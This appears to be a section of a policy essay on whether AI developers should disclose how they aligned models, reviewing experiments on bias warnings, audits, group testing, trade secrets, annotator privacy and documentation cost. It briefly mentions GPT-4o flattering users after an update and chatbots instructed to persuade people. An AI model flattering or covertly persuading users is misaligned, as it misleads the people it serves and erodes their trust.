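Three recent studies tested warnings about bias, which are the closest thing to a short public notice about how a company has set up its model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. In the third study, whose abstract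 appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a tool that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences.

| Setting | What the warning said | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | Chatbots may have instructions to persuade and may select evidence | About 46% less |
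| The same | The same, plus which side the chatbot would argue | No significant difference from the general warning |
| ChatGPT correcting economic beliefs | Its training data leaned towards the other party | 23% less |
| The same | The same, plus hints about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive | 28% less |
| Slanted writing suggestions | The tool was biased | No reduction |

The first two rows are relevant to whether companies should publish system prompts. Telling people which side the chatbot would take effectively disclosed the key instruction in its prompt, yet this worked no better than a general caution. With roughly 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Disclosure probably helps most when a deployer has told a model to persuade people. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model without such instructions had no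 detectable effect on people's attitudes.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, however, fewer participants completely reversed their mistaken belief after reading the stronger warning (22.1%) than without a warning (34.4%). Democrats and Republicans were each warned that the training data leaned towards the other side, and they argued back more. A true statement about an annotation team could have the same effect. A conservative patient who learns that mostly liberal annotators rated a model's answers may start to doubt its correct advice about medication.

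The writing tool seems to have influenced people without their noticing. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants considered the tool reasonable and balanced, and that reading the warning before writing rather than after made no difference.

Information can have a much larger effect when people see it while they are choosing. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) showed some of their 365 participants the energy use of a large and a small language model. This multiplied the odds of choosing the small one by more than 12. If 5% of people would otherwise have chosen it, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 39%. People who chose the small model then rated its quality lower, which the researchers call a placebo effect. An app that let users choose between models could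 also show results for their dialect at that point, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Auditors and the people a model affects

Auditors can use disclosures on behalf of users who will never read them. If a record shows that the example answers contained no Bengali, an auditor can test Bengali first and publish the results to pressure the developer to improve the model's Bengali. Crisan and colleagues cite evidence that public audits reduced bias at the companies they targeted, compared with other companies. This works only if the auditor has time and money and the developer cares about bad publicity. Regulators can order a correction without relying on publicity, though the AI Office's first questions to developers concerned other subjects.

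Groups that a model affects can contest a decision about its behavior once they know somebody made it. An association of Muslim users that dislikes a model's answers about polygamy can complain about their tone, but if it can read the rule behind the answers, it can also object to the rule's wording and propose an alternative. The developer is usually free to ignore the proposal.

Affected people may also notice what others miss. In three experiments described in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, 769 people looked at images that had supposedly taught an AI system to recognise emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were all white and the sad faces all Black. Most participants noticed nothing wrong, but Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, mainly when the sad faces were Black. A developer that asks only its own engineers whether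 the training data looks balanced could easily get the wrong answer.

None of these studies measured whether documenting alignment led to better answers for speakers of a particular dialect or language, or for any other group of users. The claim that it does is inferred from the separate steps.

### Would testing each group be enough?

A sceptic could agree that information helps but still see no need for developers to describe how they aligned a model, since someone could test the finished model with each group of users and publish the results. A Nigerian customer wants the chatbot to understand their complaint, and who rated the training data makes no difference to them.

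Good evidence supports the sceptic. Facts about training predict behaviour poorly. For instance, the Starling reward model's ranking of countries hardly showed up in the chat model tuned with it. Test results are also easier for people to use. When participants in the Penn State study saw a system make more mistakes with one race, they judged it by those mistakes and ignored the training data. Most of the informed participants in Erlei and colleagues' market needed only the accuracy score. Outsiders can also repeat a test, but they usually have to take a developer's word for how it recruited its annotators.

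This argument works for a company choosing between two finished models. But it depends on somebody who knows what a good result is, has tested the right groups and can do something about a bad one.

A test needs a standard for judging the model's answers. If a Nigerian customer writes "flash me", the intended meaning is a fact, so a tester can mark the model's reading right or wrong. But there is no agreed answer to whether polygamy is wrong. A tester can count how often the model condemns it, but has to ask people whether that is too often, and their answers will depend on who they are and what instructions they have. Readers of the test therefore need the same details about its judges that the sceptic thought unnecessary for the training data. Where people reasonably disagree about the right answer, a fair procedure may be the best a developer can offer, and readers can't tell whether a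 procedure was fair from its results alone.

Test results are also weak evidence of intent. Suppose a model discusses polygamy in English but declines to in Arabic. The developer may have written a rule to comply with local law, a filter may be misreading Arabic, or the training examples may have accidentally included refusals in Arabic. Users need to know the cause to decide whether to challenge the people who wrote the rule or report a faulty filter. Intent can also matter legally, because the American rules on buying AI forbid developers from *intentionally* building partisan judgments into a model. A lopsided test result would not by itself prove a breach.

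Some groups of users have not been tested at all. A developer that distinguishes ten varieties of English, four age groups and two sexes has 80 combinations to test. If the model resolves about 70% of requests, a tester needs roughly 1,300 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap between two of them. Testing all 80 would take more than 100,000 graded answers. No small company will do this, and large ones will have to choose which groups to test first.

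Training records can guide that choice. Zephyr's example answers contained no Bengali, and the model got worse in Bengali on one test. It also got worse in several other languages, so the record would have been a useful hint but not a reliable forecast. Records can also suggest behaviours that nobody has thought of testing. For example, knowing about the thumbs-up reward signal might have led people to test for flattery before GPT-4o's update.

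Publishing results by training stage is most useful where other people can use the training recipe, as with open models, or where a regulator or large customer can press the developer to make a specific repair. The usual argument that these results show what to repair is weaker than it looks, because the developer of a closed model already has them and its customers cannot retrain the model.

A developer willing to publish only a little should start with test results for each group of users. The most valuable facts to add are those that tests cannot reveal: which rules are deliberate and who approved them, which languages and varieties the training data contains, who judged the tests, and what changed between versions.

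### Secrets, contracts and annotators

Developers have a serious business reason for secrecy. Working out which example answers and rating instructions produce a good assistant costs a lot of money, and a rival could copy the result from a detailed enough document. If only one developer discloses, it pays for this work while its competitors learn from it for free.

However, companies differ widely in what they treat as secret. When Wan and colleagues' transparency index began in 2023, 82 of its 100 indicators were each met by at least one of the ten companies, which suggests that few of the facts are too dangerous for any business to reveal. No single company met more than 54, so this does not show that one company could safely reveal all 82. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies for reports, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Evidently, some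 of what they had left unpublished was not a valuable secret. A law requiring all developers to disclose would also remove the disadvantage of going first, but disclosure would still help rivals in countries without such a law.

Contracts with data suppliers can keep a developer from publishing data it wants to release. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, a former Hugging Face researcher recalls buying human preference data that the team intended to release. Legal discussions with the suppliers slowed some releases and stopped others. The researcher objects that the suppliers sold the data but still controlled whether the team could use it as planned. Collecting the data in-house would probably have helped, but the team lacked the time and money.

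A developer whose contract bars it from releasing the ratings may still be able to publish the number of annotators, their countries and the instructions it gave them. If the contract forbids that too, the developer can say so. Developers have the most influence over these terms before they sign, and a law or a large public customer that required these facts would give them a reason to insist on the right to publish them.

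Disclosure can threaten annotators' privacy. In OpenAI's survey of 19 annotators, about three people made up the 17% who were American, and adding age and religion could identify one of them. The danger is greater for someone who judges answers about religion or politics in a country that punishes dissent. Xu and colleagues would like every rating published under a code number, which might let others piece together that person's opinions. Combining small categories and showing individual records only to auditors would reduce the danger, but minority users may most want to know about the categories that are too small to publish.

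Secrecy can also fail to protect annotators. The Hugging Face team had incomplete information about its suppliers' pay and working conditions, so it asked for annotators based only in the United States, at a higher cost. That may have reduced one ethical problem, but it narrowed the range of people whose preferences the team collected.

Some details would help people who want to misuse a model. Safety training examples and filter settings could show an attacker which dangerous requests the developer failed to cover. Even disclosures that sound harmless can be exploited. If a developer announces that thumbs-up ratings affect training, an organised group can press the button for answers it wants to promote. The developer therefore has good reason to disclose the type of signal but keep its weight and the defences against manipulation confidential. This objection does not apply to most of the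 information that matters to diverse users. For example, knowing that 36 annotators use Nigerian English every day would not obviously help someone misuse a model.

Developers also worry that candour will make people trust them less. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) summarises 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted somewhat less, but those people were disclosing their own use of a tool. Warnings about the model itself had smaller effects on trust. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found a slight one. Some loss of trust is desirable if people trust a model more than it deserves.

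### Cost, length and polish

Writing a model card takes much less time than testing the model. The Hugging Face employee in Liang and colleagues' experiment spent about 40 minutes on each card. Getting results by group and stage for the imaginary customer-service model would require grading 3,000 answers, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

Repeating the training itself is the most expensive option. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes "recipe cards" that report how often a training recipe misses its target over many runs. A card based on 59 runs multiplies the computing cost of training by 59, and the paper acknowledges that this is a greater burden for a small deployer with its own hardware than for a large service. It suggests reusing existing runs and making whoever trains the model responsible for the card. A small company that only adds a system prompt would then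 document and test only its own addition. If it cannot afford to test that addition for some groups, it can mark them "untested", which costs nothing and is still useful information.

Long documents can defeat their purpose, and shorter ones seem easier to use. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), developers gave a short card about an AI system an average usability score of 67, compared with 59 for a full report. Compliance experts gave them 69 and 58, and 70% of ordinary people preferred the card. A preference for the card doesn't show that people make better decisions with it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers two views of the same records, so nothing has to be cut. Researchers can see which test settings are missing, while other readers see the plain sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Layering information this way mostly solves the problem of length,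 provided that the summary includes unfavorable information.

Disclosure may often not help, because a company chooses what to put in its own documents and can fill them with text that carries no information. Among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues examined, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections contained disclaimers. In the full set of model cards, software had apparently generated 84.8% of the sections on environmental impact. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found only 28 model cards from companies and argued that, in practice, cards fulfilled none of their main purposes well.

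True statements can mislead as well. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected a system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw signs that its training data or the people who labelled it were racially diverse. Yet a diverse team can produce a model that works badly for some groups. The line "120 people in three countries rated its replies" might reassure readers without good reason, so the summary should put it next to the results for each variety of English. Test results also need their limits stated beside them, because *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* warns that readers could mistake a good verdict on one target for a safety certificate.

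These problems are a reason to require specific entries that an auditor can check. They do little to justify dropping disclosure requirements, because a company that writes flattering documents would presumably make similar claims in its advertisements instead.

### Knowing about a decision without being able to change it

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding or controlling it. If nobody has the power to make an organisation respond, disclosure may change nothing, and it can leave individuals with the work of finding and interpreting information and seeking a remedy.

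The criticism fits many users of language models. A Bengali-speaking patient, for example, might have to book appointments through her hospital's chatbot. If the developer publishes all ten fields in Bengali, and they show that the chatbot misunderstands one request in four, she still has to use it. Disclosure could even make her position worse. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* describes how a publisher might reveal a failure rate and then treat a customer who deploys the model as having accepted the risk. The hospital could try the same argument on the patient, even though she never accepted the risk.

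A right to reach a person at the hospital by telephone would help her more than a technical annex. But someone has to know about the failures to argue for that right, and a patients' association has a better case with a published figure of one in four than with a few anecdotes. Large groups can sometimes get attention without such figures, as ChatGPT's users did when it started flattering them, but Bengali-speaking patients at one hospital are too few to do that.

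Documents can also record who took part in decisions. The recipe card in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* names whoever decided how many failures were acceptable, so readers can see whether the people those failures would harm were involved. At the hospital, the entry might show that the software supplier chose the figure and no patients took part. The patients' association would then know whom to write to, though it would still need a regulator, a court or a hospital board willing to make the supplier answer.
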